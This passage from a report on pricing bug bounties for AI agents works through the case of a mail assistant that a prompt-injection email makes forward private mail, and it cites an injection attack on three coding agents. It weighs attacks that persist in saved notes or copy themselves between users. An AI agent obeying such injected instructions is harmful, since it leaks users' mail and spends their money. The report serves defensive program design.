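The rewritten reports followed a form that Feng and colleagues designed to prevent the three errors. For the mail assistant, its main fields would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Affected component and its authority | The assistant, with the user's access to mail, calendar and card |
| Entry point | An email from anyone |
| Preconditions | Standard filters on; no approval before sending |
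| Capability gained | Send messages the assistant can read to an address the attacker chooses |
| Effect observed | Private test messages reached an outside address in 12 of 20 trials |
| Consequences claimed, recorded but not scored | Calendar changes and purchases |
| Facts not established | Whether the assistant saves text from incoming mail; how outside services would respond |

Scoring only the observed effect can underrate a flaw. In the file-overwriting case, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, counted only the file that the test had created and scored the flaw 4.0, while Opus 5.5 scored it 7.5 using the same form. Feng and colleagues conclude that the score should reflect what an attacker can do once the attack has worked.

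A bounty program could base its payment on the capability a researcher has demonstrated. Suppose a researcher has shown that an assistant will send a stranger any message it can read. Forwarding a password-reset link uses that capability, so it should count toward the payment without a separate demonstration. Buying something uses a different tool, so it shouldn't count until somebody has tested it.

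CVSS doesn't define such a capability, so a program would have to write its own examples. Researchers whose pay depends on severity would also have reason to exaggerate that field, although a triager can check it more easily than a long account of possible consequences.

### Three scenarios for the mail assistant

The developer can include unconfirmed effects in the expected loss by giving each a probability. Suppose there are three possibilities for what the flaw would do, and the chance of exploitation before the fix is still 5%:

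| If exploited | Probability | Loss | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers forward mail but find little of value | 70% | $0.3 million | $10,500 |
| Attackers also take over outside accounts and send false invoices | 25% | $2 million | $25,000 |
| The attack spreads from user to user | 5% | $30 million | $75,000 |
| **All cases** | **100%** | **$2.21 million on average** | **$110,500** |

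All of these inputs are assumptions. The $30 million corresponds to about 50,000 victims who lose $600 each. The earlier estimate of $84,500 was lower because it was based on attackers reaching only 4,000 users.

About two thirds of the expected loss comes from an unlikely case, and the developer is less sure of its probability than of any other case's. If that probability were 1%, with the mildest case's probability adjusted to keep the total at 100%, the expected loss would be $51,100. At 10%, it would be $184,750.

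Whether the developer bases the estimate on demonstrated or potential effects makes an even larger difference. The expected loss would be $15,000 if the developer assumed the mildest case, which is the closest to what the researcher showed, and $1.5 million if they assumed the worst.

### What it is worth to find out first

The developer could disable the assistant's ability to send mail until the fix is ready. Suppose this costs $100,000 in lost business and prevents all losses from the flaw. Leaving the feature on has an expected cost of $110,500, so the developer should disable it. But if the probability of the worst case were below about 4.3% instead of 5%, leaving the feature on would be better, and nobody can estimate such a probability that precisely.

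If the developer could learn the true case before deciding, it would choose differently in each:

| True case | Expected loss with the feature on | Better choice | Cost of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little of value | $15,000 | Leave it on | $15,000 |
| Takeovers and false invoices | $100,000 | Either | $100,000 |
| Spreads between users | $1.5 million | Disable it | $100,000 |

The average cost of deciding this way is:

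0.70 × $15,000 + 0.25 × $100,000 + 0.05 × $100,000 = $40,500

Without the information, the developer would pay $100,000, so the information is worth up to $59,500. Decision theorists call this the expected value of perfect information, and the developer shouldn't spend more than that to get the information.

All $59,500 comes from the 70% chance that the feature turns out to be fairly safe to leave on, which saves $85,000. If disabling the feature cost $200,000, the developer would leave it on by default, and the information would be worth $65,000, all from the chance to catch the worst case in time.

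Learning only whether the attack spreads is worth the full $59,500, because leaving the feature on is at least as good as any alternative in the other two cases. The developer therefore doesn't have to trace every possible effect to get this benefit.

A real test will sometimes give the wrong answer. If it missed a spreading attack one time in five, the test's value would fall to $45,500. That could easily happen, because an attack that spreads 8% of the time will fail to spread in all 20 trials about 19% of the time.

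Testing also takes time. If the developer disables the feature during a three-day test and expects the fix to take 30 days, it loses a tenth of the possible saving. The test is still worth up to $53,550.

### Tests on dummy accounts

The developer can run tests that would be illegal or against the rules for an outsider. GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, a public handbook for its security staff, provides test users and tells engineers to use a staging system (a separate copy of the service) when they need to assess a flaw's full impact. The engineers also write their own version of the attack instead of running the researcher's, which could be malicious.

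For the mail assistant, the developer could set up dummy mailboxes containing invented passwords, along with a test card and a shop page that it controls. The most useful test is whether an email can make one dummy user's assistant send a working copy of the attack to another dummy user.

The number of trials needed depends on how common the assistant is among users' contacts. If each user has 50 contacts and 2% of them use the assistant, each victim produces at most one new victim on average even if copying always works, so the attack can't keep growing. If 10% of the contacts use it, the attack grows when copying works more than 20% of the time, and twenty failures in a row would make growth unlikely. In a company where every contact uses the assistant, the threshold is 2%, and it would take about 150 failures in a row to rule out growth. The developer should first check how many of its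 users' contacts also use the assistant.

Tests on dummy accounts can't show whether a real customer would pay a false invoice or whether a bank would stop the payment. Dummy accounts also contain less varied mail than real ones, so the attack may work more or less often in tests than against real users.

### Paying in stages

A developer that needs a few weeks for these tests can pay the researcher part of the reward immediately. GitLab (2019) began paying $1,000 at triage for any flaw of at least medium severity, and the rest once it resolved the report. Triage took five days on average. GitLab accepts in its handbook that a first payment will sometimes be too high. Staff may pay the rest of an approved award after 30 days even if no fix has been confirmed.

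For a flaw in an agent, the first payment should cover the capability that the researcher demonstrated, and a later payment should cover any further capability that the developer's tests confirm. The program needs a deadline for the second payment, because the developer could otherwise postpone a test that might cost it money.

Programs differ on who gets the extra money when a second person shows that a known flaw is worse than the company thought. GitLab pays the new reporter the difference between the two awards. Meta may pay the new reporter and then consider whether the first reporter deserves more. Meta's approach is fairer to someone who stopped testing because the rules required it, but two researchers could exploit it by splitting one finding between them. If the developer's own tests reveal the larger effect, the first reporter should get the whole increase.

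### Published ranges and appeals

Researchers can use a published range to see in advance how much the uncertainty could affect a reward. Meta's *Payout guidelines* set a maximum for each type of flaw and list the factors that reduce it. Meta's *looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025) gives the example of a flaw that reveals personal details of the people an advertiser is targeting. The base reward for this flaw is at most $30,000, and Meta deducts from it if the attack requires a user to act or has other prerequisites.

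The mail assistant's researcher would learn little from a range as wide as Meta's, which starts at $500 and goes up to $130,000 for an account takeover. A program for agents should also specify which test results, such as a purchase on a dummy account, would move a report from the lower end of the range to the upper end.

Even with clear rules, people will disagree, as Huntr and the National Vulnerability Database did on three of four reports. GitHub requires at least two engineers to agree on the severity and the amount before it pays, and GitLab requires two approvals for high and critical flaws. These checks catch some mistakes, but the reviewers all work for the company that pays.

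Researchers have few places to take a dispute over a reward. GitLab's *Redirecting bug bounty / vulnerability report disputes to HackerOne (reply template)* instructs support staff to send them back to the original report thread, without a second review by support. A better appeal would go to someone who took no part in the first decision. The program could keep the number of appeals manageable by requiring new evidence, such as a test result that the first reviewers didn't have.

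Seeing past decisions would help both sides. For reports submitted from 1 December 2026, Google will automatically publish any that earned $10,000 or more under its main program, at least 30 days after the flaw is fixed. A researcher could then compare her flaw with similar ones. The policy doesn't cover smaller rewards, so a report that Google valued at $3,000 because it doubted the claimed reach may never become public.

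### One weakness in several products

The payments for Aonan Guan's attack on three coding agents show how companies currently value a weakness that their products share. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Google paid $1,337. With $100 from Anthropic and $500 from GitHub, the total was $1,937. Each company valued the effect on its own product, and none paid for the discovery that the same method worked on all three.

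Guan expects the method to work on other agents that read outsiders' text and hold both tools and secrets, including email agents. He hasn't demonstrated this, and a program that paid for that wider reach would repeat the models' error of mistaking possible effects for real ones. A researcher who wants credit for several products should test the attack on each of them.

Each company that has to change its product should pay for the flaw in that product. If a change to a shared model would stop the attack everywhere, the model's developer should pay as well. But nobody in this arrangement has a reason to count the total loss. If five mail assistants had the same weakness and each had an expected loss of $110,500, the total would be $552,500, but each developer would consider only its own loss. 0DIN partly corrects for this by paying higher rewards for flaws that affect several products.

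### When variants count as one flaw

If a company treated every attack with the same underlying cause as one flaw, it would pay for prompt injection only once, since all such attacks exploit the same weakness in language models. That would be unreasonable, but so would treating each wording as a new flaw, because an automated tool can reword an email thousands of times.

A more practical test is whether the same fix stops both attacks. The answer then depends on which fix the developer chooses:

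| Later report | If the assistant can write only to approved addresses | If the user must approve every action that follows a stranger's email |
|---|---|---|
| A reworded email forwards messages to a stranger | Same flaw | Same flaw |
| The original email deletes calendar events | Separate | Same flaw |
| An email leaks messages through an image address | Separate | Separate, if images load without approval |
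| A calendar invitation makes the assistant forward mail | Same flaw | Separate |

If someone reports a variant of a known flaw before the developer has chosen a fix, the developer can make an initial payment and decide later whether the variant is a new flaw. It is new if it still works after the fix. Someone who shows that a known flaw reaches further than expected should be paid the increase in its value, even if the same fix stops both attacks.

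When a report chains several new flaws into one attack, GitLab scores each flaw separately for its public record but bases the reward on their combined effect. If a later report adds a new flaw to one that GitLab has already disclosed, only the new one counts. Rewarding the combined effect gives researchers a reason to look for the next step in a chain. According to the post on tianpan.co, programs that pay only for individual findings teach researchers to stop at the first.

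The same-fix test also makes narrow fixes more expensive. After Guan's report, Anthropic blocked one command used in his attack but left the agent with more tools than a security reviewer needs. Guan says the method still works in principle with a different text, though he didn't try to bypass the fix completely. A company that had to pay for each new version of an attack would have a stronger reason to remove the unnecessary tools.

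Researchers could take advantage of this by saving up variants and submitting one after each fix. The developer can make that less profitable by asking for all known variants in the original report and by attacking its own fix before releasing it.

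## Setting the size of the reward

The developer of the mail assistant has confirmed the flaw and put the expected loss at $110,500, but it doesn't have to pay the researcher that much. A reward is a price for finding and reporting a flaw. It should be low enough that the developer is still better off with the report, and high enough to give researchers a financial reason to look.

### What a report is worth to the developer

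The ceiling on the reward is the loss the report prevents minus the cost of triage and repair. The $110,500 loss is for 30 days of exposure, so it applies if the report ends the exposure 30 days sooner than it would otherwise have ended. If triage and repair cost $20,500, the ceiling is $90,000.

The 30-day assumption is the weak point of this estimate. If nobody else would have noticed the flaw for six months, the chance of exploitation would be 26.5% (1 − 0.95⁶), and with an average loss of $2.21 million, the ceiling would be about $565,000. If the developer's own engineers would have found it a week later, the ceiling would be about $6,000. These figures are slightly low because they subtract the full cost of the repair, which the developer would often have had to make later anyway.

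The ceiling also depends on whose losses the developer counts. Only $12,500 of the $84,500 estimated earlier fell on the developer. A developer that ignored its users' losses would conclude that the report wasn't even worth the cost of the repair.

A developer that paid the ceiling would be no better off than if it had never received the report. If it pays less, it can spend the difference on other security work, including rewards for other researchers.

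### What makes a search worthwhile

A researcher decides whether to search before knowing if there is anything to find. The reward for a success therefore has to cover the searches that earn nothing:

floor = hours × hourly value of time ÷ (chance of a payable flaw × chance of reporting it first)

Suppose a search takes 80 hours and the researcher could earn $75 an hour from other lawful work, so the search costs her $6,000. If she has a 25% chance of finding a payable flaw and a 60% chance of being the first to report it, she gets paid for 15% of her searches. The floor, which is the smallest reward that covers her time, is then $6,000 ÷ 0.15 = $40,000. Over 100 such searches, she would spend $600,000 worth of time and collect 15 rewards of $40,000, which also total $600,000.

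The 60% chance of being first is slightly pessimistic for an ordinary program. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) puts duplicates at 30–40% of submissions, which would make the average submission's chance 60–70%.

| Change to the example | Floor |
|---|---|
| None | $40,000 |
| The researcher's time is worth $25 an hour | $13,333 |
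| The chance of a payable flaw is 10% | $100,000 |
| The chance of being first is 30% | $80,000 |
| AI tools cut the search to 8 hours plus $200 in model fees | $5,333 |
| The same, but rivals have the tools too and the chance of being first is 15% | $21,333 |

In this example, AI tools reduce the cost of the search by 87%. If everyone has them, though, the reward floor falls by only 47%, because searchers compete to report first.

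When searches are cheap, the developer can also run them itself instead of paying outsiders. If a search costs $800 in time and model fees and has a 25% chance of finding a flaw, the developer spends about $3,200 per flaw. Unlike an outside researcher, it doesn't have to allow for the chance that someone else reports the flaw first. It should run these searches before opening a reward program and keep the rewards for flaws that its own tools miss.

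### Why researchers accept less

Most rewards are far below $40,000. For a flaw like the mail assistant's, the highest base amounts that the large programs list run from $5,000 to $15,000. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) analyzed HackerOne data in which the median bounty was $367.

Part of the explanation is that many flaws take much less than 80 hours to find. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, distinguish professional researchers, who treat bug hunting as a major source of income, from incidental ones, who come across a flaw while using a product. An incidental researcher spends no time searching. If she needs four hours to write the report and has a 60% chance of being the first to submit it, a $500 reward covers her time.

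A find in a well-known product also builds a researcher's reputation, which can lead to a job offer or consulting work. Sridhar and Ng report that programs attract many more researchers once they start publishing the flaws people find. One search can also produce several finds. If 80 hours spent learning how an assistant handles mail gave a researcher three chances at a reward instead of one, the floor for each would fall to $13,333.

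Other researchers already have a salary. Varonis and Aim Security sell security products, and the publicity from the Copilot flaws was probably worth more to them than any bounty. According to Dark Reading's *You Break It, They Buy It*, an older HackerOne survey of nearly 1,700 researchers found that about 14% got at least 90% of their income from bounties and another 25% got at least half. The other 61% got most of their income from other sources.

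A researcher who has already found a flaw may accept almost any reward, because she can't recover the time she spent. A developer can take advantage of this once by paying little, but the researcher and the people she tells will remember the payment when they decide where to search next.

### How reports respond to pay

Researchers measure the response to pay as an elasticity, the percentage change in reports divided by the percentage change in pay. At an elasticity of 0.2, raising pay by 10% brings 2% more reports.

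Sridhar and Ng used over 3,800 monthly observations of individual HackerOne programs, from August 2014 to January 2020, to estimate how the number of valid reports varied with the bounty, the program's age, the speed of fixes and several other factors. The median program received four valid reports a month. For that program, they estimated an elasticity between 0.1 and 0.2, which means that a 10% higher bounty would bring in 1% to 2% more reports, or at most about one more a year. They conclude that researchers mostly have motives other than money.

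They also think their estimate is probably too low, because they couldn't control for the severity of the flaws. Another reason to suspect this is that their method corrects for reverse causation in the arrival of new programs and the speed of fixes, but not in the bounty itself. HackerOne found that payments rise with a program's age, which suggests that companies raise bounties when reports become scarce. If so, high pay will coincide with few reports even if it attracts researchers.

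Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, studied a single large increase in rewards. In July 2024, Google raised the maximum reward in its top tier, which covers flaws in its most sensitive domains, from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the lowest tier unchanged. The main dataset covers 957 bugs from 487 researchers in 2023 and 2024. For comparison, they used two Google programs whose reward tables did not change.

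| Bugs | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 (0.09–0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 0.24 (0.08–0.58) |
| Exceptional reports | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.34 (0.36–5.39) |
| Top tier | About 0.3 | About 3.3 | 7.24 (2.20–32.44) |

The apparent response in the top tier is very large, but its interval is wide because the baseline was roughly one bug every three months. The elasticities also divide by the average reward Google paid, which depends on the mix of bugs as well as the reward table. In the two comparison programs, that average rose by 76% even though the reward tables hadn't changed.

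A test for a sudden jump in July 2024 found one in top-tier bugs but no clear one in bugs overall. When Wang and colleagues excluded bugs in Google's cloud products, which got their own program that October, the overall increase disappeared, but the increases in top-tier bugs and exceptional reports remained. The number of newcomers didn't rise. Existing researchers moved towards more valuable targets, and a small group of very productive new researchers joined.

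Google's monthly spending on rewards rose from about $53,000 before the raise to $202,000 after it, estimated by multiplying the monthly bug counts by the average rewards. That is about $11,500 for each of the 13 additional bugs a month, even though the average reward was $4,175, because Google also paid more for bugs that people would have reported anyway. The same calculation gives about $16,800 for each additional exceptional report.

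The two studies agree more than they first appear to. In both, the total number of reports hardly responds to pay, with an elasticity of about 0.2. The most valuable reports, however, seem to respond strongly, so a developer with more money to spend should use it to raise the highest rewards in its table.

That advice probably holds for agents, since turning an injected email into a purchase or a spreading attack takes effort that only professionals put in. But the elasticities don't transfer, because both studies end before AI tools changed bug hunting and neither covers attacks on agents. Anyone who can write an email can try to hijack an agent, so there may be more incidental researchers than for ordinary software, and small rewards may attract even more weak reports.

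### What economic models add

Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024), in *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, model a bounty program as a race between researchers and attackers to find the same severe flaw. The effort of each researcher in their model is:

effort = K × (r + p) ÷ ((n + m) × c)

Here K is the chance that a severe flaw exists, p is the bounty, r is the value of the reputation gained, n is the number of researchers, m is the number of attackers, and c reflects the cost of searching. Attackers follow the same rule, with their illicit gain in place of r + p.

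A dollar's worth of reputation motivates a researcher as much as a dollar of bounty, so a famous company can pay less. The best bounty for a severe flaw rises with the cost of a breach and with the attacker's gain. The mail assistant's developer is little known and its product can access money, so by this reasoning it should pay more than its size suggests. If AI makes searching cheaper for researchers and attackers equally, the race to find flaws speeds up but otherwise stays the same, whereas the best bounty rises if AI helps attackers more.

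In the model, attackers and researchers look for the same flaws. This assumption is doubtful for ordinary software, where the two groups often use different techniques, but more plausible for a mail agent, because anyone outside the company has to get in through what the agent reads.

### Exploit markets

Some researchers could sell a flaw instead of reporting it. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites the 2024 price list of Crowdfense, a company that buys exploits. Crowdfense reportedly offered $5–7 million for an attack on iPhones, up to $5 million for Android, up to $3.5 million for the Safari browser, and $3–5 million for WhatsApp or iMessage.

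Flaws in AI agents seem to have no public price. They may still be sold privately, but the forwarding email would be a poor product for these buyers. Pesoli and colleagues explain that buyers pay the most for exclusive, reliable attacks with a low risk of detection. The forwarding email fails 40% of the time and leaves a copy of itself in every target's mailbox, where anyone who finds it can reuse it. The developer can also disable the attack overnight by changing its own servers. An attack that takes over a coding agent on an engineer's computer might interest these buyers more, since it could give them access to a company's systems.

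Criminals can also use the email themselves instead of selling it. If an attack on 2,400 mailboxes costs the victims $1.44 million, even a small part of that would exceed any reward the developer could offer. A bounty brings in honest people who would otherwise have spent their time on something else, but it won't win over someone willing to commit fraud.

A few people may be in between. Sridhar and Ng describe a suggestion by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, that researchers report more readily when a flaw is hard to turn into money. Consistent with this, financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies in other sectors. But they may simply have fewer flaws, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the difference is statistically significant.

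*The Wolves of Vuln Street*, an older study by HackerOne with researchers from MIT and Harvard, found that paying for tools that discover flaws reduces attackers' stock of unknown flaws more efficiently than raising prices does. The developer of an agent could buy a researcher's program for generating attacks and run it against every new version.

### Floods of reports

Rewards also attract people who haven't found anything. The makers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, ended their bounty in January 2026 because of fake and AI-generated reports, and since February they have accepted reports without paying for them, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026). The bounty had led to about 87 confirmed flaws for a little over $100,000, The Stack reports.

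Other bug bounty programs then paused too. HackerOne paused its Internet Bug Bounty in April because reports arrived faster than recipients could check them and fix the flaws, according to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026). Before Google paused bounties for product flaws in its open-source software, it had complained in March about invented and low-impact bugs, according to Keverenge's *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (2026). Intel has suspended a program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw. Experts suspect AI-generated reports are the reason, but Intel hasn't confirmed this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program amid flood of invalid AI slop* (2026).

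Pesoli and colleagues' cost model shows why cheap reports are expensive for whoever receives them:

cost per confirmed flaw = (cost of generating reports + cost of checking them) ÷ number of confirmed flaws

Suppose a model writes 1,000 reports at $1 each, checking each one takes $50 of an engineer's time, and 2% describe real flaws. Each confirmed flaw then costs $2,550, of which $50 is for writing reports and $2,500 is for checking them. If someone submits all 1,000 reports unchecked, they spend $1,000 and the program spends $50,000 on checking.

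Rules against spam don't help when correct reports arrive faster than engineers can handle them. Daniel Stenberg, the founder of curl, writes on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that the reports have changed since about March 2026 from "AI slop" to "high quality chaos". TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its March update and 966 in September's.

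A program in that position could pay for repairs as well as reports of flaws. Google is directing researchers to its Patch Rewards Program, according to ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026). But AI-written repairs need checking too. TechRadar describes a test by the security company 1Password in which 49.3% of such repairs left at least one way to carry out the attack.

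### Remedies and their costs

Programs have tried many ways to discourage weak reports. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) collects most of these examples.

| Remedy | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refundable deposit | Cantina keeps it for spam and returns it for good-faith mistakes | Hard on people with little money or no bank account |
| Limit for newcomers | Immunefi allows one report per 24 hours until the first paid one | Delays a newcomer with several real finds |
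| Reputation requirement | Node.js blocks researchers with no record on HackerOne | Excludes a first-time reporter with a serious flaw |
| Payment threshold | Sherlock withholds payment from people with too few valid reports | Experts who are new to the platform work unpaid |
| Working demonstration | GitHub has required one since May 2026 | Some proofs would amount to a real attack |
| Quality multiplier | Microsoft pays more for clear and complete reports | Favours good writers, including machines |

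A deposit works if spammers lose it much more often than honest researchers do. Suppose the lowest reward is $4,000 and 2% of machine-written reports turn out to be valid. Each machine-written report then earns its sender $80 on average. A $100 deposit, lost 98% of the time, costs the sender an average of $98 per report, so spamming no longer pays. An honest researcher who gets her deposit back 95% of the time loses an average of $5 per report. But if the reward is $20,000, a 2% chance of winning it is worth $400, and a deposit large enough to deter spammers would also keep out many honest researchers.

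Oyama and colleagues extend Gal-Or and colleagues' model to ask whether rules that make participation harder help the company. These rules affect researchers but not attackers, who never submit reports. In their main example, stricter rules reduce the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If reports cost nothing to process, the company's total costs rise by 9%, because attackers find more flaws before researchers do. At the highest processing cost they tabulate, total costs fall by 16%. The more a breach would cost, the more expensive reports must be to process before stricter rules save the company money.

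These percentages come from illustrative inputs, and the model contains no worthless reports, so it leaves out the main benefit of a rule against spam. It is more useful as a warning against judging such rules by results per researcher. In the example, those results improve because the remaining researchers each succeed more often, but the company becomes less safe.

The paper also gives a test that companies can apply to their own records. A rule has certainly helped if it saved more than the cost of a breach multiplied by the drop in valid severe reports. If a deposit saved the mail assistant's developer $60,000 a year but led to one fewer severe report, it would fail this test, because an attack would cost $2.21 million on average. The test is strict, since it assumes that attackers find every flaw that researchers no longer report. But even if attackers had only a 5% chance of finding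 the unreported flaw, the expected loss would be $110,500, which is more than the deposit saved.

Oyama and colleagues conclude that a filter that removes only worthless reports is better than any barrier to taking part, but that such filters are hard to build. They may be easier to build for agents than for other software, because the attack is usually text and a program can check whether it worked. The mail assistant's developer could let researchers upload an email, run it ten times on dummy accounts, and send the report to a person if the attack succeeds at least once. An email that works 60% of the time would fail all ten trials in only about one in 10,000 cases, while an invented flaw would almost never pass.

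Attackers could use this service to improve their emails, but they can already do that with their own accounts. A bigger weakness is that some real attacks depend on an unusual mailbox, so researchers need a way to ask for a human check. A language model shouldn't make that decision alone, because in Feng and colleagues' tests up to 42% of the models' ratings were wrong by two or more severity levels.

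### A schedule for the mail assistant

This schedule pays for capabilities that a researcher demonstrates on test accounts without any click by the victim.

| Capability | Base reward |
|---|---|
| Changes or deletes calendar events | $4,000 |
| Sends private messages to an outsider, or buys something with a test card | $20,000 |
| Leaves instructions in the saved notes that do either of these in later sessions | $35,000 |
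| Copies itself to another user's assistant | $60,000 |

Four rules adjust the amount:

- An attack that needs a click earns half.
- The researcher gets the base reward for the highest capability, plus a quarter of the base reward for each additional one.
- Report quality multiplies the total by 0.8 to 1.25. A good report includes the number of trials, a control with harmless emails and all known variants.
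- The developer pays for the demonstrated capability at triage and for anything its own tests add within 30 days.

The amounts are judgments, but the ceiling and floor limit them. The top reward is above the $40,000 floor, so a professional has a reason to spend two weeks looking for an attack that spreads. It is also far below the $1.5 million expected loss from such an attack. The reward for reporting a flaw that lets attackers steal messages is below the floor, but this flaw is easier to find and many researchers accept less.

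The quality multiplier has a narrow range so that the quality of a report can't affect the reward more than the severity of the flaw, as it can in Microsoft's tables. With this range, a perfect report of stolen messages earns $25,000, less than the $28,000 for a poor report of lasting instructions.

The researcher who reported the forwarding flaw recorded her conditions and trials but included no harmless emails, so the multiplier is 1.0 and she receives $20,000 at triage. Suppose the developer's tests then show that the same email can delete calendar events but can't buy anything, alter the saved notes or copy itself. She receives another $1,000, a quarter of the calendar reward, which brings her total to $21,000 out of a possible $90,000. If the tests had shown that the email could copy itself, she would have received at least $65,000.

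A small developer may not be able to afford many such payments. It could start by inviting a few researchers, since public programs receive about ten times as many invalid reports as invitation-only ones, according to Sridhar and Ng. Based on their model, Gal-Or and colleagues suggest inviting fewer experts than the number of attackers the company expects.

### Signs that a schedule is failing

A rising share of duplicate reports means researchers are competing for the same easy finds or fixes are too slow. If duplicates reached 60% of valid reports, the chance of being first would fall to 40% and the floor in the main example would rise from $40,000 to $60,000. Serious researchers would then leave unless rewards rose too. Fixing flaws faster is usually cheaper than raising rewards, and it reduces duplicates because researchers can't report a flaw that has already been fixed. In Sridhar and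 Ng's data, the median time to fix a flaw was 52 days.

Disputes are a problem mainly when researchers win them. If researchers often win appeals at one level of the table, the description of that level is probably unclear, and the developer should add examples. A program with no disputes may still be failing if researchers have given up on it.

A lack of severe reports is the hardest sign to interpret, because it can mean either that the product is secure or that the program doesn't attract researchers. It can also happen by chance: a program that averages three severe reports a year has a 5% chance of getting none in a given year. Programs also tend to receive fewer reports as they age. To find out why severe reports are missing, the developer can hire a team to attack the assistant for two weeks. If the team quickly finds a severe flaw that nobody reported, the rewards are too low or the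 rules are keeping people away.

If nobody reports a flaw, the developer can raise the top reward step by step until somebody claims it. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) describes a proposal in which the reward grows steadily with time and only the first reporter gets it. The developer then doesn't need to know in advance the lowest reward a researcher would accept. A researcher who waits for a higher reward risks losing it to someone who reports sooner, but users stay exposed while the reward rises.

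Repeated payments for the same underlying cause suggest that the developer is blocking individual emails instead of fixing the weakness they exploit. After three $20,000 rewards for emails that make the assistant forward messages to strangers, the developer has spent $60,000 and the assistant can still email anyone. Limiting it to approved recipients would probably have cost less. The developer should therefore track the total it has paid for each cause and compare it with the cost of a lasting fix.
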